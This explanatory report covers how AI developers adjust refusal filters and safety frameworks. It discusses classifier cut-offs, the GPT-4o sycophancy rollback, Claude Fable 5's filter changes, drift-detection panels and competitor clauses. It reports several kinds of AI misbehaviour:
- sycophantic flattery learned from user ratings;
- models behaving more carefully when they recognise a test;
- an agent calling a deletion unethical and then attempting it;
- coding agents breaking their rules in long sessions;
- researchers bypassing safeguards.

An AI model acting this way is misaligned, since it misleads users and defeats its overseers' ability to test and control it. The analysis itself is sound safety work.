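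A strict cut-off can also waste reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers can read 5,000 blocked conversations a day, chosen at random, and ban the accounts behind the harmful ones. Under the strict cut-off, they read about 10% of the blocked conversations and find 9 or 10 harmful ones, while under the looser cut-off they read half and find about 42. If banning determined attackers prevents more harm than blocking individual requests, the looser cut-off could be safer.

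Users who find a control too irritating may turn it off. Claude Code has a setting that skips every permission request, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Anthropic responded by letting classifiers decide which actions to stop, so that users would have less reason to use that setting. Irritated users can also leave for a product with weaker filters, in which case the refusal protects nobody.

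The harm from a false positive depends on what the product does after blocking the request. In Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers blocked requests. A user asking about symptoms may lose very little from this, but a researcher who needs the stronger model gains nothing from an inadequate answer. A company that offers a good fallback can therefore set a stricter cut-off for everyday questions than one whose product only refuses.

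### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with more weight on user approval, and had to withdraw it within days. GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognized as a possible danger to mental health. Training had shifted the limit on how far the model would go along with a user, without any change to a filter.

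OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

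The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI's account describes no experiment that separates their effects, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions), including those on behavior. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests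 that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and the testers' vague unease, and it went with the scores. The A/B test offered little protection against this mistake because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the training. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the test.

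The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored the feedback over the weekend and later thanked the people who had spoken up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users may have noticed the problem because they were judging more than the single response that a thumbs-up rates. Someone who has used a flattering model for two days can see the pattern.

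OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It promised to announce subtle updates too. It had not announced this one because it expected the effect to be small.

### How Claude's limits moved in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has since moved the model's refusal limits in both directions. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards were conservatively tuned and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The biology filter blocked nearly everything on the subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question later got a normal answer.

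The first change made a safeguard visible after users complained, but did not loosen the filters. Anthropic had restricted help with developing advanced language models and hidden this safeguard from users. In a statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company explained that visible safeguards need to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with few false positives, or unnecessary blocks. After the complaints, a spokesperson apologized in a statement to Fortune (2026) and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

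The next change tightened the safeguards. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended both models for all users and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

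Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any dangerous ability unique to its strongest models. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but if it was right, it made work harder for programmers by tightening the filter without evidence of a larger danger.

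On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology filter after rewriting the rules for what it should block, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the filter on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic had started with such a broad filter because holding the model back until it had a better one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In November it accepted a delay of that kind when, as Eadicicco reported, it paused general releases of new advanced models.

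Anthropic checked that the new filter "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends), but the August announcement gives no figure for the harmful requests it misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the announced 85% reduction in blocks came from a better filter and how much from accepting more risk.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, but it also updated the safeguards so that they caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A wider margin can produce fewer false positives if the filter also becomes more accurate. Anthropic tightened the limit because of the model's abilities, not because of an incident.

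A company can also reduce unnecessary blocks by exempting some users. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic gives qualifying security professionals access to filters that block less. For other users, the filters may still interrupt work such as malware analysis. Suppose half of the 50,000 harmless conversations blocked each day under the strict cut-off come from professionals the company can verify. Exempting them would prevent 25,000 blocks a day without changing the cut-off for anyone else. The number of misses would stay at 5 unless attackers obtained or stole verified accounts, so the protection would depend partly on the identity checks.

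All of these changes come from one company over about half a year, and they don't show how limits have moved elsewhere.

### A fixed panel of prompts

The most direct way to detect drift in a refusal limit is to give every release the same set of prompts and compare the results with those of a dated baseline release. The set should include both harmful prompts, which the product should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer, because a product that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone.

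Suppose the panel has 1,000 harmful prompts. The baseline release refuses 95% of them, and each later release refuses 0.5 points fewer. If p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates of two releases and n is the number of prompts, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For the first step, from 95% to 94.5%, this is about 1 point. The fall of 0.5 points is therefore half a standard error, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The usual test, which requires about two standard errors, would detect a real fall of this size only about 7% of the time. The comparison with the baseline is different:

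| Release | Refusal rate | Fall since previous release, in standard errors | Fall since baseline, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 91% | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 89% | 0.4 | 5.0 |

After 12 releases, the product answers 110 of the harmful prompts instead of 50. A team that compared each release only with the last one would probably never have found a problem, even though the increase since the baseline is about five standard errors, far too large to be chance.

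Every release adds another comparison and another chance of a false alarm. The team could reduce false alarms by setting the threshold at three standard errors instead of two, but this would delay detection from about the fifth release to the seventh. A larger panel would also help, but the team would need about 31,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a single 0.5-point step, and reusing the prompts and keeping the baseline takes much less work.

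A panel only works if it goes through the same filters as real users' messages. The contractors' exchanges with Claude ran without the biological weapons filters. A panel sent through their interface could have revealed this gap on the first day, but one sent through the public product would not have. The team should run the panel on each route into the product, including those for exempt customers.

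Outsiders can run panels too. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that puts harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and, as a control, to Opus 4.8. If the control answers a question that Fable 5 blocks, the question is probably not the problem. According to the write-up, Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so the results apply only to the time of the test. A panel therefore needs to run on a schedule as well as at each release. The Fable 5 test can detect unnecessary blocks but not harmful prompts that the classifier misses, because that would require sending some.

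### Comparing the same prompts

The formula above treats the two sets of results as if they came from different prompts. But each prompt appears in both, so the team can do better by pairing the results and looking only at the prompts whose outcome changed.

Let b be the number of prompts that the old release refused and the new one answers, and c the number that changed the other way. The net fall is b − c prompts, and if nothing has really changed, b and c should be about equal. Dividing the net fall by its standard error gives

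z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

This is McNemar's test. Suppose that between the baseline and the twelfth release, 70 prompts change from refused to answered and 10 change back. Refusals fall by a net 60 prompts, or 6 points, as before, but z is 60/√80, or 6.7, instead of 5.0. For a single release with 8 changes one way and 3 the other, z is 1.5 instead of 0.5, which is still too low for an alarm. z is higher in both cases because pairing removes most of the uncertainty about which prompts happened to be on the panel.

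Reviewers can also read the newly answered prompts. If all eight concern the same toxin, the team learns of a pattern that the refusal rate would not show.

Models can respond differently to the same prompt, so the team should first test the same release twice. If 8 prompts change one way and 3 the other between those two runs, the same result between two releases is not evidence that they differ. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces this noise.

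The filter's scores can give an earlier warning than its decisions. Suppose it blocks anything above 0.5, and the average score of the harmful prompts falls from 0.8 to 0.65 over several releases. The filter may still block almost all of them, but by a smaller margin, so attackers need to disguise their requests less. Scores from different filters are not comparable in this way, because each filter has its own scale.

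### When a panel goes stale

A fixed panel of test prompts becomes less useful over time. Developers learn which prompts are on it and fix those cases, or the prompts end up in training data. Attackers also invent methods that the panel doesn't cover. The refusal rate on the panel may then stay at 95% while the rate on new kinds of attack falls.

The correct response to a test prompt can change too. When Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August, some questions that the product had blocked on purpose became ones it should answer. A single refusal rate for the whole panel would have fallen sharply and looked like erosion. It is better to report separate rates for clearly harmless prompts, prompts in the safety margin, dual-use prompts and clearly harmful ones. If the update worked as Anthropic described, refusals should have fallen in the safety margin and stayed about the same for dual-use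 and harmful prompts.

New prompts are necessary, but replacing the panel breaks the comparison with the baseline. One solution is to run both panels on the same release. If that release refuses 91% of the old prompts and 84% of the new ones, the 7-point difference comes from the prompts. If the next release refuses 83% of the new prompts, refusals have fallen by 1 point. A more reliable solution is to keep the baseline release, including its filters and settings, and run every new panel on it. The team should also keep part of the original panel secret and unchanged.

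A panel can only detect problems that someone thought to include. OpenAI's offline tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy well, so running them more often would not have helped. The expert testers did notice something, which is why testers' impressions belong in the record alongside the refusal rates, even when the testers can't say exactly what is wrong.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* acknowledges that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", listing this as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned behavior. That assessment concerns a model's own harmful tendencies, but test awareness could also affect a refusal panel. If the model refuses 95% of harmful prompts in tests and 85% in real use, the panel overstates its caution by 10 points. As long as that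 gap stays constant, the panel still measures changes correctly. But if refusals in real use fall by 6 points while the model gets better at recognizing the panel, the panel's score may not change.

Evaluators can make panel prompts harder to recognize by copying the style and length of real conversations, including spelling mistakes, and by mixing the prompts into ordinary traffic. They can also use a second detector to find similar real conversations and compare how the product handled them with the panel's results. If the two sets of results begin to diverge, evaluators should trust the panel less.

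For agents, evaluators also have to check what the model does, because it may refuse in words and then act anyway. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven models that could access files and run code. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one case, the agent called this unethical and illegal, then repeatedly read the database and tried to run code to remove the record. A panel that scored only the text would have counted this as a refusal. The study used only four tasks and older models, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is today.

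### Compliance within a long session

A panel of single prompts measures how a product behaves at the start of a conversation. A model can also become less compliant as a session goes on. This change is separate from drift between releases and needs its own test.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured goal drift in three models working as coding agents: GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each session had 12 programming requests in random order, and the agent's standing instructions included a rule that favored one value over another, such as a requirement to skip a security check to save time. In some sessions, the code contained comments opposing the rule, from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a warning about regulators. The researchers ran each setup ten times per model and used pattern matching on the code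 to check whether the agent broke the rule.

Violations tended to increase over the session, especially when the comments opposed the rule. The increase was clearest for GPT-5 mini under the rule that put efficiency ahead of security. When the comments argued for security, it broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. An AI judge that counted only deliberate violations found the same rise, from none at the start to 100%. The requests came in random order, so harder tasks at the end of the session cannot explain the rise.

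Most of this drift was towards security and privacy, so the agents disobeyed their instructions in order to be more careful. This is still a problem for anyone relying on those instructions, and an attacker could exploit it by planting false security warnings in the code. Drift also occurred in the other direction, as when Grok Code Fast 1 broke a privacy rule after comments included the argument that anonymizing the data made it less useful.

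The study does not show that length alone causes the change. In the sessions with comments, the agent encountered more comments as the session went on, so session length and pressure rose together. Without comments, the models rarely broke most of the rules. Violations rose for two models under a rule that favored convenience over security, but the AI judge did not classify them as deliberate, so the models may have failed to follow the rule. The programs were also small, and the rules were somewhat artificial.

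A product team can measure the effect by placing the same panel prompts at different points in otherwise ordinary sessions. Suppose a model follows its rules 98% of the time on the first request and 1 point less often on each later one. Its compliance averages 96% over sessions of five requests. If customers start running sessions of 20 requests, the average falls to 88.5%, while a panel of single prompts still shows 98%. The team should record how long real sessions are and test at those lengths. Otherwise, it may not notice when a change in how customers use the product weakens the product's protection, because there is no new release to compare.

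## Allowing for what competitors do

A company can also change a safety threshold because of how another company behaves. In Cyert and March's formula, this happens when managers compare their firm with similar ones. A competitor clause makes this comparison part of a safety policy by stating what the company may or must do if its rivals are more or less careful than it is.

The reasoning behind these clauses usually relies on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to a danger compared with some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with absolute risk, the total danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year without AI, 3% once one company has released a poorly protected model, and 3.2% after a second company releases a similar one. The second model adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk just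 before its release, but the total is then 2.2 points higher than it would be without AI. A company that looks only at the smaller figure will find it hard to justify expensive safeguards.

Companies mostly define dangerous abilities against baselines that rivals cannot change. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice weapon maker with the help available from 2021 tools, according to excerpts collected by METR. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023, and the misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assume a world without generative AI. Companies take rivals into account at the next step, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs.

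### The clauses of four companies

The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In a separate document on legal requirements, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it may lower its safeguards only in the same area of risk. For example, a rival's unprotected hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons.

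OpenAI attaches conditions to any such change. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The full text, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, also requires OpenAI to share information that supports its claim to have stronger safeguards.

Anthropic now has three commitments that depend on competitors, and all of them can only increase protection. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that meet its AI research threshold:

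- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until it has one or loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.
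- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The second commitment is easy to escape because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make the argument, the chance that all five can is only 33%. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies.

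Google DeepMind's framework considers the safeguards on other public models in every assessment of misuse risk, not only after a triggering event. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Under the framework, security below the recommended level may also be adequate if it is at least as strong as that of models with similar abilities. The framework does not specify which models, so the wording would allow a comparison with the least secure. For risks from automated AI research, competitors' models count towards the judgment on security but are not listed as a factor in judging other safeguards.

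Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 8, 2026 (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026), Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including those of other companies, to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might work. Its first framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Two equally dangerous models from different companies could both have stayed below those thresholds, since neither was unique. Under the current version, a model reaches the High threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whatever else is available. One part of the Critical threshold's definition still uses the old test.

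| Company | How rivals come in | What may change | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards may fall but must stay stronger than the rival's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead, all relevant rivals are safe, or one has a better, affordable safeguard | Protection may only rise | Nothing specific to these commitments, beyond its regular Risk Reports |
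| Google DeepMind | Similar models are available or have a certain level of security | The protection it considers sufficient may fall | No public notice, but it aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Meta | Outside models serve as a comparison | Its expectations about risks and safeguards, and in some cases a Critical rating | Test results for comparable models in its release reports |

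OpenAI's disclosure rule is the strictest of the four when a company weakens its protection. Google DeepMind's approach involves no separate adjustment to announce, so outsiders may never learn that a rival's safeguards affected a decision.

### Two companies with different standards

Suppose two companies hold safety standards of 90 and 60, and a company that adjusts closes 20% of the gap with each release. If both adjust, the stricter company drops to 84 and the laxer one rises to 66 after one release, and they eventually meet at 75. If only the stricter company adjusts, it drops to 84, then 79.2, and both end at 60. If only the laxer company adjusts, both end at 90.

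| Who adjusts | After 1 release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 84 and 66 | 76.2 and 73.8 | 75.1 and 74.9 | 75 |
| Only the stricter company | 84 and 60 | 69.8 and 60 | 63.2 and 60 | 60 |
| Only the laxer company | 90 and 66 | 90 and 80.2 | 90 and 86.8 | 90 |

The three cases have the same companies and starting standards and differ only in the permitted direction, which makes a difference of 30 points.

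The companies need not adjust equally fast. If the stricter one closes a share *a* of the gap per release and the laxer one a share *b*, they meet at

(90*b* + 60*a*)/(*a* + *b*)

If the stricter company closes 20% of the gap and the laxer one 5%, the result is 66. So a rule that lets standards rise or fall can still produce a low standard if cutting protection is quicker than building it.

OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival adds a floor, but that floor moves with the rival's level. If OpenAI had to stay 5 points above the laxer company, it would stop at 65 instead of 60. If the laxer company then fell to 40, OpenAI's floor would fall to 45.

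In transport, regulators have used comparisons with other systems to raise standards. Williams and colleagues describe a European principle under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. They also say it would be strange for an airline to ask a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Misjudging a rival

A company has to know how careful its competitors are to correctly follow a clause that allows for what they do. This is hard to know because companies keep some safeguards secret and others don't show in a model's behavior. Williams and colleagues add that bias may lead a company to overrate its own safeguards and underrate a competitor's.

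If the clause lets a company lower its standard to match a rival's but never raise it, errors in judging rivals do not cancel out. Suppose two companies both have a standard of 90, and at each release each misjudges the other by 10 points, too high or too low with equal probability. A company that thinks its rival is at 100 does nothing, while one that thinks its rival is at 80 closes 20% of the apparent gap and drops to 88. On average, each company loses a point per release. After 20 releases they are both at about 70, although neither was ever responding to a real difference. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore an important protection, but OpenAI does not explain how it would confirm them.

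Even with perfect information, matching a rival's weaker safeguards can increase the total risk. Misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold, since two models with different strengths may be more useful together. Accidents depend on the number of users, so a second company that drops its protection against harmful medical advice exposes its own customers as well. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

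Small increases in risk also compound. If ten companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up 63% higher, yet each company could conclude that its own contribution was too small to matter. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would not prevent this unless someone also capped the combined increase.

### A model of the race

The companies in the two-company example adjust by a fixed rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) instead asks how much safety competing teams would choose if each wanted to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so caution always slows a team down. If the winner's safety level is s, the probability of disaster is 1 − s.

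A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety:

s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity among the five reduces the risk to 60%. A larger μ also lowers the risk, because winning then depends more on skill than it did before and less on cutting corners.

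A race between two teams with full enmity is more dangerous when they know each other's skill. The leader can then set its safety level no higher than its lead without falling behind. The average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% without that information. This weakens the hope that openness alone will calm a race, but the result concerns only information about skill. Information about safeguards could have a different effect.

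Under the same assumptions, suppose one of two teams binds itself to full safety, and the other knows this before making its own choice. The second team then doesn't need to cut as many corners to win. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team still wins a third of the time. But once its rival is cutting fewer corners, the careful team could do better by secretly lowering its own standard, so its commitment has to be hard to break.

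With four rivals, the careful team achieves much less. The others still have to beat each other, so they choose a safety level of about 0.25. The risk falls only from 80% to 75%, and the careful team almost never wins. The benefit of being the only careful team therefore depends heavily on how many other companies are close to the lead.

The model leaves out several things that matter to real companies. It has one race with one prize, while AI companies release systems repeatedly and can respond to each other. In the model, safety only slows a team down, but in practice it can also attract customers. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The model also has no regulator, and its teams cannot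 copy each other's safeguards.

### Why a company might not hold out alone

Anthropic gives the most developed argument against one company keeping a demanding safety standard that its competitors don't. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one careful company paused while others continued, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could then end up less safe, even though the company had kept its promise.

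Anthropic adds that circumstances had become less favorable than it had hoped in 2023, when it expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But test results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer studies could be finished. Governments had also moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness.

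Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stresses how much effort even the existing ASL-3 protections took and does not expect sufficient regulation soon.

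The dispute with the US military shows that the underlying problem is real. Axios reports that hours after the government punished Anthropic for its refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement allows a wide range of military uses. If a customer can get much the same product elsewhere, one company's refusal may do little to prevent the use it objects to.

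The argument has limits. Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation of a situation in which it would pause while careless rivals continued, but it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". The argument is strongest for long pauses and for dangers that any of several companies could cause. It does not justify dropping protection against accidents among a company's own users, because a rival's behavior does not affect those accidents.

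### Why it might hold out anyway

The strongest criticism of these changes comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line, and that some cited conditions about competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

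They object partly because a company will feel the most pressure to release a dangerous model when its rivals are about to do so. If the promise lapses then, it binds the company only when it is easy to keep. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and that Google DeepMind reverse its "backsliding".

Conditional promises can also prevent anyone from moving first. Suppose two companies are both at 60, and each promises to move to 90 once the other has done so. Both can keep their promises by staying at 60 forever. The Future of Life Institute sees this problem in recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive in favor of being able to slow or pause development. All the statements depend on other companies stopping at the same time, and no company commits to going first.

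Critics also say the companies helped create the conditions they now cite. Max Tegmark, the institute's founder, told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and said of the race, "It's their fault". GovAI argues more mildly that if the core problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind all of them. It says Anthropic's efforts had fallen short of what the company's own argument implied. Amodei has since called for mandatory testing and for a ban on training or releasing models above certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

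The panel's finding covers four companies whose changes differ a lot in size. In its first framework, Meta said it would "stop development" of a model with a critical risk it could not reduce. Its current framework allows development to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". This is a softer promise, but it still makes further work conditional on safety. The institute is also an advocate in this debate, as it organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Despite its criticism, the panel gave Anthropic the highest grades both overall (C+) and for safety frameworks (B−).

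### Evidence of movement upward

Safety policies have spread among competing companies, which suggests that competition does not always pull standards down. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later, according to METR. Some companies also introduced filters for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on the policies in writing their own requirements.

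This is good evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices, and it happened while Anthropic's policy still appeared to contain a firm promise to pause. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the change, because METR was promoting the idea in 2023 and governments organized the summit. Publishing a policy also demands much less of a company than delaying a model. Four of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index still had not published a full framework.

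Companies also adopted similar weaker provisions. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind introduced a comparison with other companies in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind removed a line saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on what others did. The order of events does not prove who influenced whom, but it is consistent with a process that can raise or lower standards.

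Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards tries to make upward movement a formal policy. It resembles the case in which only the laxer company must move, but it covers only affordable improvements. If the laxer company could afford to close only half the 30-point gap in the example, it would stop at 75. GovAI values the promise and hopes other companies will copy it. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the cost is comparable, and the clause does not require it to explain a decision not to match.

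The clearest test so far is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

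Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. In an essay quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argued that companies needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. He did not require a rival to delay too. Anthropic therefore delayed training unilaterally for six weeks, which it had treated as potentially harmful when it argued for version 3.0.

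*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial". But the delay binds only Anthropic, and other developers can keep training, so the effect on the whole field is probably smaller.

This fits Anthropic's argument that one company cannot make the whole field safe. But the stated aim of the delay was to improve Anthropic's own security and alignment, which it can do even if nobody else slows down. If 100 people worked on safety for those six weeks, they would do about 12 years of one person's work. Whether that outweighs the lost time depends on what they achieve, which nobody can know yet.

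The delay also shows that a leading company can afford to hold out briefly. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, so a company with less money might not have managed it. A six-week delay is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would wait a year, or keep waiting if a rival took the lead.

OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A company gives up far less by calling for guardrails than by postponing a model. If another leading company delayed its own training in the coming months and cited Anthropic's example as a reason, that would be much stronger evidence that one company's restraint can raise the standards of others.

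## Judging whether a change is justified or erodes safety

A company can move a threshold because of its own results, its users' complaints or its rivals' conduct, and any of these can lead to a good decision or a bad one. By definition, a change is erosion if it lowers protection without evidence that the danger is smaller. Outsiders can seldom establish either point directly, so they also need indirect evidence, such as the timing of the change. Six questions cover both:

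1. Did the company make the change before or after a model neared the threshold?
2. Is the new evidence about the danger, or only about the cost of the rule?
3. Would the opposite evidence have tightened the rule?
4. Who decided, and who gains?
5. Is total protection higher or lower once compensating measures count?
6. What would reverse the change?

A question helps only if justified changes and eroding ones tend to get different answers. Suppose 80% of eroding changes are made when a model is close to the threshold, but only 30% of justified ones are. An evaluator who starts at 50% should then put the chance of erosion at 73% if the model was close to the threshold and 22% if it wasn't. A second answer that pointed to erosion equally strongly would raise the 73% to 88%, but only if the two answers were independent. They often aren't, because a change made when the model is close to the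 threshold usually also benefits the people who want to release it.

### Why the answers differ

A change to a threshold deserves more scrutiny when a model is already close to crossing it, because the company can then word the change to let that model through. Earlier on, nobody knows which release the rule will delay. A late change is still not proof of erosion, because a company learns most about a threshold when it first tests a model that might cross it. The evaluator should check whether the change alters the outcome for that model. If the model stays blocked under the new wording, the timing hardly matters.

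Evidence about danger comes from incidents, measurements of what a model can do, and tests of whether safeguards stop an attack, while evidence about cost comes from delays, lost customers and computing bills. A company can legitimately consider cost, but if it loosens a rule for that reason, it is accepting more risk and should say so. A flaw in a test doesn't by itself justify loosening a rule either, because it makes the size of the danger less certain, and the true danger could be larger than the company thought.

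An evaluator can expose one-sided standards by asking what a company would have done if the evidence had pointed the other way. Suppose the company drops a test as too noisy after a model fails it. If noise were the real reason, the company would also have dropped the test after a pass. A company with an honest estimate of a danger can't expect the next test to lower it, since the estimate should already include any good news the company expects. If the evidence is equally likely to point either way each time, the chance that ten revisions in a row all loosen a rule is 1 in 1,024. An evaluator can look up what the company did the last time a test went badly, or ask it to write down before a test what it would do after each result.

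People who gain from a release can accept weaker evidence for it without being dishonest. Approval is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from someone who gains nothing from the release and has the power to refuse it. Approval from a reviewer who has never refused a release provides little evidence about whether a change is justified.

Counting compensating measures protects a company from unfair criticism when it loosens one rule but tightens another that matters more. It also prevents undeserved praise for new safeguards when the danger has grown faster than the protection. For example, if a company halves the share of attacks that its safeguards miss, but each successful attack now does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by half.

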